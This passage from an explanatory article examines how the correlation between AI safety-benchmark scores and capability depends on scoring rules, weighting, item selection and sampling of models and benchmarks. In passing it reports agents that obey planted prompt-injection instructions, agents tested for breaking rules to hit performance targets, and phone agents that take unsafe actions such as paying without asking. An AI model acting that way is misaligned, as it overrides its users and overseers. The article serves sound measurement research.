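where a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly a question depends on each ability. The researchers did not label the benchmarks in advance. Two main dimensions emerged, which they identified as general reasoning and safety. The sign of such a dimension is arbitrary, and the table reverses Ai2's sign for safety so that a positive correlation means safer.

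| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | +0.97 | +0.21 |
| HarmBench | +0.32 | +0.90 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | −0.16 | +0.84 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | +0.46 | +0.53 |
| BBQ | +0.85 | +0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ scores correlate with general reasoning more strongly than scores on four of the six reasoning benchmarks in the analysis do. Their near-zero correlation with safety is weaker evidence, because most of the safety benchmarks test responses to harmful requests, so the "safety" dimension is mainly a tendency to refuse them. Even a perfect test of social bias might not correlate with that tendency. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce different dimensions and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

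The analysis also found differences within benchmarks. Scores on most of HarmBench follow the safety dimension, but scores on its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, align more with the reasoning dimension. The same is true of the 250 harmless prompts, out of 2,250 in WildJailbreak, that test for over-refusal.

The choice of BBQ score affects what developers tell the public. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported with the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer model's higher BBQ accuracy may come mostly from better reading comprehension.

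### When inability counts as safety

Overlap can also make weak models look safe. In AgentHarm, for example, the safety score is one minus the harm score, which is the share of a harmful task's grading criteria that the agent meets. On a task with five criteria, an agent that refuses gets a safety score of 1. An agent that tries to do the harm but loses track after meeting one criterion gets 0.8, although it showed no caution.

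*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the harm score helps distinguish attacks that make an agent do real damage from attacks that stop it refusing but also leave it too confused to finish. *AgentHarm* (2024) records refusals separately and instructs the grader not to count a message about technical problems as a refusal. The problem arises only when analysts use the harm score alone to measure caution.

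Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had the best AgentHarm safety score in the audit by Wang and colleagues, but it often failed to produce usable answers on another agent test. Its safety score alone does not show how often it refused and how often it just failed. The distinction may matter less for the panel as a whole, since the adjusted correlation with jailbreak resistance fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the safety score with a refusal rate.

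WMDP has the reverse ambiguity because wrong answers count as safe, and Desai and colleagues scored refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, so its result combines refusals with gaps in knowledge.

#### Phone agents that do nothing useful

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured inability directly by testing eight models that operate smartphones, using 700 moments from real phone use when the next action could cause harm. In one, a user wants to download a song and the screen shows a subscription page. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. A model may also tap somewhere irrelevant, which costs the user nothing but isn't evidence of good judgement.

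The main analysis covered 684 moments that a program could score. The researchers recorded how often each model took the safe action, took the unsafe action or did nothing useful. They then compared two measures with the models' success on ordinary phone tasks. The first is the share of moments at which a model took any relevant action, safe or unsafe. The second, conditional safety, is

safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

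Ordinary success had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with relevant action and 0.239 with conditional safety. Tang and colleagues concluded that failing to do anything useful mainly reflects inability, and that general skill does not reliably predict safe choices.

Their published rates can also be used to calculate the correlations for two other measures, and to recalculate all four without AutoGLM, by far the weakest model on ordinary tasks.

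| Measure | AutoGLM's result | Correlation with ordinary success | Without AutoGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe action | 90.5% | −0.01 | +0.70 |
| Safe action | 19.0% | +0.62 | +0.77 |
| Any relevant action | 28.5% | +0.91 | +0.79 |
| Conditional safety | 66.7% | +0.24 | +0.71 |

AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action about as often as the best models, but mostly because it did nothing useful. Capability and safety appear unrelated when safety is measured by the absence of harm, but they correlate fairly strongly when only safe actions count, even though the models' actions are the same under both measures.

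The last column weakens the paper's conclusion about safe choices. Without AutoGLM, conditional safety rises clearly with ordinary success, so the low correlation of 0.239 depends on one model out of eight. With so few models, both correlations are imprecise.

Another problem is that conditional safety compares models on different moments. AutoGLM's 66.7% covers only the roughly 195 moments at which it took a relevant action, and those may have been easier. Leaving out the other moments is the same kind of filter as excluding models that cannot complete a test, except that it removes questions instead of models.

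An experiment provides better evidence that inability can look like safety. The researchers removed the screenshots from 200 of the moments, so the models could not see what they were doing. The average share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the average share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the models would score as safer without the screenshots on a measure that counts only harm.

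The "nothing useful" category also reflects factors other than inability. In 98 cases, a model asked the user for help when the expected safe action was something else, such as tapping a particular button. Counting these as safe changed the two main correlations only slightly, to 0.873 and 0.192. But when the researchers used a prompt that required less checking with the user, Claude Opus 4.6's share of useless actions rose from 38.0% to 51.5%. The prompt did not make the model less able, so instructions also affect this category.

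### How the scoring rule changes the correlation

Many safety benchmarks must score answers that are neither harmful nor clear refusals. Shaik and colleagues studied this with 26 small language models, from 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmark suites, scoring harmful answers 0, ambiguous ones 0.5 and safe ones 1. On HarmBench, where any answer that neither complies nor openly refuses is classed as ambiguous, 55% of the answers from a subset of 16 models were ambiguous. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, the figure was 6%.

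When ambiguous answers score 0.5, a model that answers every request with gibberish averages 0.5, and so does a model that refuses half of the requests and fulfils the other half. If ambiguous answers count as safe, the first model's score rises to 1, and if they count as harmful, it falls to 0. The second model's score is 0.5 in both cases.

Shaik and colleagues tried several such rules on the real answers. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places out of 16, compared with 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests. If weaker models give more ambiguous answers, the choice of rule will also change the correlation with capability, as it did for the unusable answers on InjecAgent.

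The evidence that weaker models give ambiguous answers more often is indirect. Ambiguous answers were more common when the text was less fluent or less related to the request, and among models not trained to follow instructions (r = −0.49). The correlation with model size was weaker (r = −0.27) and could be due to chance. The researchers did not compare ambiguity with a capability score or have people check the ambiguous answers.

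They propose multiplying the average score by the share of answers that were not ambiguous. This reduces the gibberish model's score from 0.5 to 0, but a model that fulfils every harmful request also gets 0. The adjustment also makes the score depend more on fluency, which could strengthen its correlation with capability. Reporting the shares of harmful, safe and ambiguous answers separately is more informative, and the researchers also recommend this.

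#### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge has no ambiguous category, but its main score has another flaw. The benchmark contains 571 records of what AI agents did, and a model must label each one safe or unsafe. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

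A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results scored below this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could somewhat distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

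F1 barely distinguishes two of the other models, although they made opposite kinds of error. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records, and its published results imply that it labelled nearly everything unsafe, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702.

Specificity, the score on harmless records, has the opposite weakness, because a model that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 0.5 for any model that always gives the same answer. The table shows how each score correlated with capability among the 20 models that had both results.

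| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Every row is calculated from the same model verdicts. An analyst who used F1 would conclude that R-Judge is largely a capability test, but one who used specificity would find it almost independent of capability. The contrast held when Wang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn. F1's correlation with MMLU stayed between 0.72 and 0.82, and specificity's stayed between 0.04 and 0.32.

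R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise danger in a record. More capable models may really be better at this skill, so a strong correlation with capability is not necessarily a fault. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the skill as evidence of how the model itself behaves. After adjustment for knowledge, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at +0.04 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and at −0.20 with resisting jailbreaks. With 20 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

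## How the mix of benchmarks and questions changes the correlation

Researchers and developers often average several safety benchmarks into one score. For the same models, the correlation between that score and capability can be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which benchmarks go into the score and how much each one counts.

### Weighting an average safety score

A hypothetical suite has two safety tests. The first measures refusal of harmful requests and correlates with capability at −0.3. The second measures willingness to answer harmless requests and correlates with capability at +0.5. The two tests correlate at −0.6, a conflict like the one between real refusal and over-refusal benchmarks.

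If both scores are standardised and the refusal test has weight w, the correlation between the average and capability is

r = [w × (−0.3) + (1 − w) × 0.5] / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) × (−0.6))

| Weight of refusal test | Weight of harmless-request test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | +0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.22 |
| 75% | 25% | −0.16 |

The numerator of the formula is the weighted average of the two separate correlations. It determines the sign of the result, which changes when the refusal test's weight passes 62.5%. The denominator is the standard deviation of the combined score, which is small here because the two tests partly cancel each other out.

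Analysts can set these weights without noticing, because averaging raw percentages gives more weight to the test with the wider spread of scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points for refusal scores and 5 points for harmless-request scores. A plain average then ranks models as if the refusal test had a weight of 75%, so the correlation is −0.16 instead of +0.22.

Adding similar benchmarks has the same effect. Two more refusal tests that correlate at 0.89 with the first and with each other double the suite to four tests without covering any new kind of behaviour. If all four tests count equally, the correlation falls from +0.22 to −0.17.

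An average of several tests can also correlate with capability more strongly than any one of them does. Suppose five tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with capability and 0.1 with one another. Their average has a correlation of 0.57 with capability, because averaging cancels much of what is particular to each test and keeps what they share.

### Three dimensions in eight safety benchmarks

Real safety benchmarks differ enough for these effects to matter. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions in total. They analysed the answers with a form of item response theory in which questions differ in discrimination as well as difficulty. The probability that a model gives the safe answer is

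P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ and b are again ability and difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models above and below that difficulty. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the probability is 62% if a is 0.5 and 88% if a is 2. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, which on most of these benchmarks is a refusal.

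The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every question to find how many underlying traits could account for the correlations among the eight abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%.

| Dimension | Benchmarks | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
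| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | By a language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By a text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By searching for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests, and they rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a high score means the model answers them. Its correlations with the other two benchmarks are between −0.67 and −0.77, which is more strongly negative than in the invented suite.

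Given these figures, an equally weighted average of the three standardised benchmark scores has a correlation of about −0.3 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that are better at answering harmless requests therefore tend to have lower overall safety scores, even though the average counts that skill in their favour.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raised the average correlation among the three scores from −0.18 to +0.78. But the average with that score reversed measures strictness, and a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests, which few people would call safer. Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score, would make the same reversal automatically. In the invented suite, the resulting score would have a correlation of −0.45 with capability. Statistics can show that two tests conflict, but someone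 still has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable for each harmful request refused.

The number and meaning of the dimensions are less certain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not clearly decide between two and three, and they describe the names as summaries, not validated concepts. Differences in scoring may explain part of the separation between the three groups, just as shared formats seemed to raise the correlations in the study by Desai and colleagues. The last column of the table shows that the groups differ in scoring method as well as in content, and the two "contextual harm" benchmarks are the only ones scored by searching for set phrases.

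The study shows that popular safety benchmarks conflict strongly enough for the weights to matter. It did not compare any of these scores with capability, so it does not show what the overall correlation would be for these 134 models.

### Which questions decide a benchmark's ranking

The mix of questions within a benchmark can also change the correlation. A question that all models pass or all models fail adds the same amount to every score. If every model passes 150 of a benchmark's 200 questions, the other 50 determine the ranking. A safety benchmark might consist mostly of short, simple requests and still correlate strongly with capability, because the few questions that separate the models are long and technical.

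Item response theory measures how much a question reveals about a model's ability with a quantity called information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information when the model has an even chance of passing it. At that point, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so a small share of the questions can provide most of the information that distinguishes models.

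Some questions may also favour one developer's models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, checks for this by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If a question measures only refusal of harmful requests, two models with the same estimated refusal ability should be equally likely to pass it, whoever developed them. If some questions give one developer's models an advantage that their general level of refusal does not explain, and those models are also among the most capable, adding more such questions will raise the correlation between safety scores and capability.

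Pass rates also count every failure equally, however serious. On a test with 95 questions about minor harms and five about weapons, a model that fails all five weapons questions scores 95%, while one that fails ten minor questions scores 90%. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. If more capable models refuse minor requests more reliably but give more dangerous help with weapons, a pass rate will mostly reflect the improvement on minor requests.

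### How questions and benchmarks are chosen

Benchmark makers rarely choose questions at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts recording how each was made. The categories in the table overlap because many benchmarks combine several methods.

| How the makers chose questions | At least partly | Exclusively |
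|---|---|---|
| Targeted: deliberate choices to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: everything that meets stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: whatever data was readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: chance selection from a defined range | 17.1% | 7.0% |

These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of them were about alignment, so the figures for safety benchmarks alone could differ.

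Choosing questions for convenience can exclude those that would separate models. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from it doesn't test how models handle large numbers, which they struggle with.

Reuse makes benchmarks resemble one another. In the same review, 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some material from earlier ones, and 7.7% took all of it from another. When two tests share questions, their scores agree partly because of the overlap, and a suite that includes both tests counts the shared questions twice. Reuse can also spread questions that are faulty or depend heavily on reading skill.

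Which safety benchmarks exist also depends on what is practical to test. Yu and colleagues found that 68% use a single exchange with the model and 89% use a fixed dataset, so an average over all of them would measure little of how models behave in long conversations. Coverage of topics is uneven too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks of how agents behave. Nine deal mainly with risks from several agents interacting and four with direct misuse, but none deals mainly with reliability, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords its task. Averaging all 40 equally would weight each topic by the number of benchmarks researchers have built for it.

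### Questions that a particular model failed

Researchers have good reason to prefer tests that current models fail, since a test that every model passes cannot rank them. For example, when Li and colleagues compared agents on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey planted instructions, they used a version with stronger attacks because the ordinary attacks almost never succeeded against most of their models.

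Selecting individual questions this way can create a correlation that the full pool of questions doesn't have. Suppose five models each answer 70% of a pool of 1,000 questions safely. The benchmark's makers keep only the 300 questions that model E, the most capable, answered unsafely. Model D comes from the same developer and tends to fail the same questions, while the other three models fail different ones.

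| Model, from least to most capable | All 1,000 questions | The 300 that E failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 70% |
| D | 70% | 40% |
| E | 70% | 0% |

The models are equally safe on the full pool, but their benchmark scores have a rank correlation of −0.89 with capability. Leaving out E only weakens this to −0.77, because D still does badly on the questions E failed. If the makers had instead filtered with model A, and B came from the same developer as A, the correlation would have been +0.89.

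The effect of filtering on the correlation can also change direction as a benchmark ages. Keeping the questions that a leading model fails makes that model and its relatives look unsafe, which lowers the correlation when the benchmark first appears. Later models with different weaknesses will score higher even if they are no safer overall. Because these models are usually also more capable, the correlation across old and new models will tend to rise.

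### Tasks chosen because larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize selected sets of questions for showing inverse scaling, in which models perform worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that participants submitted a set of questions with plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers offered a $100,000 grand prize and up to 15 smaller ones, depending on how strong and important the result was. After the first round, participants could see results on other models, improve their entries and resubmit them.

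The contest was a sensible way to find out whether larger models do worse on some tasks. The winning entries cannot show how common such tasks are, because participants had no reason to submit tasks on which larger models improved. Adding the winning entries to a safety suite would lower the suite's correlation with capability, at least among models like those the participants used.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of the prize tasks on larger models and found that performance on six of them fell at first and then recovered. The correlation between model size and score on such a task depends on which sizes the panel includes. Suppose five models of increasing size score 60, 50, 40, 55 and 70. The rank correlation with size is −1 for the three smallest, +1 for the three largest and +0.3 for all five.

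The prompt also affected the trends. When the researchers added a single worked example, the trend on every task became U-shaped or flat. When they also had the models reason step by step, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks improved steadily with model size. The original trends therefore depended on the models and prompts used as well as the tasks.

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, may have gone through a similar change, from a negative correlation with capability to a strongly positive one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites earlier research that found more falsehoods from larger models on this benchmark. By 2024, Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of more than +0.8 between chat models' TruthfulQA scores and their capability. The newer models differed in training as well as size, so scale alone may not explain the change.

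*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* applies the prize's approach to a different kind of scale, the amount of computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. It uses tasks built so that accuracy falls as this computation increases. Like the prize entries, these tasks show that the effect can happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Changes that a robustness test leaves out

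Selection can also hide a conflict by leaving out the cases that would reveal it. One example comes from research on robustness, which is how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. Across many image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on changed data rise together, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This suggests that improving ordinary accuracy also improves robustness, but the pattern can also arise because the changes are too mild to reveal a difference between the two.

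Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. In most of the training data, colour predicts the right answer well, so a classifier can do well by using colour and ignoring shape. The table compares three invented classifiers, one of which uses shape alone and is right 75% of the time.

| Classifier | Ordinary test: colour is right 90% of the time | Mild change: 80% | Reversal: 10% |
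|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Uses colour for half of the images, shape for the rest | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Uses shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary accuracy has a perfect positive correlation with accuracy after the mild change and a perfect negative correlation with accuracy after the reversal. If a benchmark included only the mild change, better classifiers would appear more robust, even though the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy is the one that fails badly when the colours are misleading.

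Experiments on Colored MNIST show the same dependence on what the data include. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard training methods did well on groups of images in which colour was a good clue and poorly on a group in which the clue was reversed. Adding another group with a helpful clue left a large gap between the worst result and the typical one, but adding a second reversed group made the gap much smaller. A researcher with a more balanced collection might therefore miss a serious weakness that is visible when only one group is reversed.

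Errors in the training data can also change the sign of the correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained classifiers on Colored MNIST with different shares of wrong labels. Accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on changed data were positively correlated when few labels were wrong and negatively correlated when many were. A negative correlation also appeared on a set of satellite images, so the effect is not limited to artificial colours. The negative correlation disappeared when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

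Safety tests for language models can have the same gap. A model might refuse any request that contains a word such as "kill". On a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, this shortcut would look like good judgement. Questions about how to kill a frozen computer program would expose it, as would harmful requests in mild language. If a suite contains neither, the correlation between its scores and capability cannot show whether more capable models judge requests better or just apply the shortcut more consistently.

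### Do four agent benchmarks agree?

Even when researchers use several benchmarks, the choice matters if they rank models differently. Shaik and colleagues found that some small language models did well on one safety suite and much worse on another. Li and colleagues used twelve recent models to test agreement among four agent benchmarks: AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

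Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W averages 1/m for m unrelated rankings, so chance would give about 0.25 here. They reported 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results (p = 0.94) and found no evidence that the benchmarks agree. Grok 4.20, for example, had the worst results on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo.

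If four safety tests are unrelated to each other, they cannot all be measures of capability. The squares of their correlations with capability can add up to at most 1, so if all four correlations are equal, none can exceed 0.5. An analyst who chose one of the four tests could still find a very strong correlation, but only if the other three correlations were weak.

But the evidence that these four are unrelated is weak. Ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, and one attack in 50 succeeded against the other, so the benchmark barely separates them. On AgentHarm, ten of the models scored between 0.04 and 0.20 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, with only 50 tasks each, and their confidence intervals all overlap. This much noise would hide moderate agreement. When tied models share a rank, the published scores also give a W of 0.19, not 0.10, though this is still below the chance average.

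A more serious doubt is that the AgentDojo scores may be reversed. In the published table, planted instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo, but never on InjecAgent, even with the stronger attacks. Li and colleagues explain that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and note that most parts of AgentDojo rank the models similarly. But the parts would also agree if all the scores were reversed. The researchers calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which would be a mistake if that score already counted successful attacks.

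It is unclear from the published figures whether the AgentDojo column actually shows the share of attacks that each model resisted. If it does, W rises to 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01. The four benchmarks would then agree more closely than chance can easily explain, and Grok 4.20 would have the worst result of the eleven models on all four.

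## Random and blind sampling as a test of the correlation

To test whether a correlation between capability and safety scores depends on their own choices, researchers can select models and safety benchmarks at random. They list the models and benchmarks that the claim covers, randomly draw some of each, and calculate the correlations in that sample. If a correlation was strong because of a convenient selection, it should usually shrink. If it stays strong, selection from the list no longer explains it, although a common cause or overlap between the tests still could.

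The written list is called a sampling frame. A frame might list every version of every chat model that a particular service offered on one day. Random sampling means drawing from the frame by chance, with known probabilities that need not be equal. Blind sampling means that the person or rule making the selection has no access to the results.

A random sample is not blind if researchers can draw 20 models by lot, look at the correlation, and redraw until they get the result they want. Choosing the newest model from each developer is blind, because the rule ignores every score, but it is not random. It excludes all older models, which tend to be less capable. A single random draw that nobody can secretly repeat avoids both problems. For example, researchers could publish the sampling frame first and then take their random numbers from a later public lottery.

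### Sampling compared with other safeguards

Blind scoring, preregistration and private test sets protect other parts of a study.

| Practice | What it involves | Error it prevents | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Chance decides which listed entries to include | Systematic preference for some entries | Gaps in the list |
| Blind sampling | Whoever selects has no results | Including models or tests because of their scores | Rules that favour one kind of model |
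| Blind scoring | Graders don't know which model wrote an answer | Leniency towards particular models | Unrepresentative models or questions |
| Preregistration | An outside registry stores a dated plan before the results exist | Changing the analysis to suit the results | A poor plan |
| Private test set | Developers can't see the questions | Training on those questions | Unrepresentative models or questions |

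A study can use blind selection without random sampling or preregistration. Before the second stage of their expanded audit, Wang and colleagues fixed a list of 17 candidate models and set eligibility rules based only on technical records of the runs. The rules were blind to the safety scores, but the researchers did not choose the candidates at random or preregister the plan.

### Why benchmarks need sampling too

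A study with hundreds of randomly drawn models can still mislead if it uses four hand-picked safety benchmarks. Psychologists had the same problem with the words they chose for experiments. In 1973 Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and described it using a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the story of two experimenters in the context of language models. One wants to show that some measure of performance is higher for nouns than for verbs, and the other wants to show the opposite. Each picks a random set of nouns and verbs, tests participants on it, and finds a statistically significant difference in the hoped-for direction. Both results can be correct for the words tested. The mistake is to generalize them to all nouns and verbs while accounting for chance only in the choice of participants. This treats the words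 as fixed, although other words could have given a different result.

In a capability correlation, the models correspond to the participants and the benchmarks to the words. Suppose the correlations between safety benchmarks and capability average zero across a large population of benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.4. An analyst draws four benchmarks at random, averages their correlations, and tests whether the average differs from zero, allowing only for chance in the choice of models. If the errors in the four correlations are unrelated, a study of 40 independent models will find a significant average about 47% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 400 models, it will do so about 81% of the time, because a larger sample of models gives a more precise average for those four benchmarks but doesn't make them more representative of the population.

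Error rates this high also appear in simulations of language experiments. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases two common tests could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Wolsiefer explains that when an analysis of implicit attitude measures ignores variation between test materials, its conclusions extend to new participants only if researchers reuse exactly the same materials. A "significant" finding may not replicate with a comparable set.

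Using a single benchmark can also make it unclear what a researcher is measuring. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) argues that failing to sample test materials threatens construct validity as well as generalisation. A correlation found with one honesty benchmark may come from something peculiar to that benchmark.

Psychologists have known about the fallacy for half a century, but *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found that researchers seldom accounted for the sampling of materials, despite many warnings. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the warning for language models and recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate the effects of interest while allowing for random variation between items.

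The choice of safety benchmarks varies widely. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) found that nine popular evaluation suites used 26 open safety datasets in total. The most common, TruthfulQA, appeared in only four of the nine suites, and five of the 11 datasets in one suite appeared in no other. These suites date from 2024 or earlier, but they show that two competent teams can easily measure "safety" with mostly different tests.

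### A sampling procedure

A study that samples both models and benchmarks could follow these steps.

1. State the population. For example, the claim might cover chat models that outsiders could use on 1 September 2026, and published English-language safety benchmarks for such models.
2. List the frame. Publish the names and versions of all the models and benchmarks that fit the description, along with the sources used to find them.
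3. Fix eligibility rules that make no reference to scores. A rule might require that a model accepts text of a certain length, or that a benchmark's questions and scoring code are available.
4. Draw models by developer and benchmarks by risk area, using published random numbers.
5. Record a prediction with an outside registry. It should give the expected average correlation, a range, and the result that would count against it.
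6. Run every drawn model on every drawn benchmark, and run the same capability tests on all the models.
7. Report every missing result, with its reason, and show how far the correlation could move if the missing scores were very high or very low.
8. Resample developers and benchmarks together to obtain an interval.

The third step needs care because many rules that look technical depend on a model's ability. For instance, requiring readable answers tends to remove weak models. Unreadable answers should therefore be counted as missing results in the seventh step, after the model has entered the sample.

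Researchers can prevent one company from dominating the panel by drawing developers first and then one model from each. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen series, so a plain random draw of 20 would include almost four Qwen models on average.

When the analyst samples developers first and then draws one model from each, a model from a sampled developer's family of 36 has one chance in 36 of selection, and a model from a family of two has one chance in two. If the claim concerns all listed models, the analyst must give the first model 18 times the weight of the second. If it concerns the typical developer, the two models count equally. These weightings can give different answers, so the analyst has to specify which population the claim covers. Very unequal weights also make less efficient use of the data, so a study of all listed models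 would do better to draw several from the largest families.

Benchmarks should similarly be grouped by risk area before sampling. In the catalogue of 40 agent benchmarks by Li and colleagues, four deal mainly with direct misuse. A simple random sample of 12 would miss all four about 22% of the time. Drawing a fixed number from each risk area guarantees that the sample includes misuse benchmarks. The results again need weights if an area's share of the sample differs from its share of the catalogue.

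The analyst calculates the interval by resampling developers and, separately, the benchmarks within each risk area. Resampling developers alone would ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks, just as the two experimenters ignored the uncertainty that came from their choice of nouns and verbs.

A mixed-effects model is an alternative. *DEPART* (2026) used one to compare the performance of seven language models across 54 languages and about 18 benchmarks. The mixed-effects model treats combinations of benchmark and model, and of benchmark and language, as random, and pulls estimates based on little data towards zero. The study had only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so it could not separate effects specific to a combination from noise. A safety study that runs each model once per benchmark has the same limitation, and repeated runs would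 remove it.

*DEPART* also shows why an average should be reported with a measure of spread. It examined how much a model's performance depends on the number of pieces it splits each word into. The effect was positive for some models and negative for others, so a single coefficient for all of them was near zero. Positive and negative capability correlations can cancel in the same way.

### How many models and benchmarks?

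Random selection does not rescue a small panel. Wang and colleagues drew their seven-model subsets at random, and many still showed strong correlations by chance. Fisher's method gives the number of models a study needs. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

because z has a standard error close to 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation is. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% level, the study needs

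n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The last column of the table assumes that the models come in groups of five from one developer, with a resemblance of 0.5 within each group. The number of models then has to triple.

| True correlation | Independent models needed | Models needed in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 | 582 |
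| 0.3 | 85 | 255 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 87 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 57 |

Fisher devised the method for Pearson's r. Spearman's ρ is slightly noisier, so it requires more independent models, about 31 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 90 for 0.3.

There may not be enough developers to reach these numbers. The 41 models in Wang and colleagues' expanded panel came from 12 organisations. If the resemblance between models from the same organisation is 0.5, no number of models from those 12 can provide more information than 24 independent models would, which is too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.5. A study could test every listed model and describe that list without sampling error, but it could not reliably detect a modest correlation that would also hold for other developers.

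The number of benchmarks has a separate effect. If a study draws k benchmarks from a list of K, and their correlations with capability have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average correlation is

SE = (s / √k) × √(1 − k/K)

The second factor adjusts for the share of the list that the study has tested, and is zero when the study covers the whole list. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.4. Its two list lengths match the catalogue by Li and colleagues and the review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues. Either could be a starting point for a sampling frame.

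| Benchmarks drawn | From a list of 40 | From a list of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.06 |

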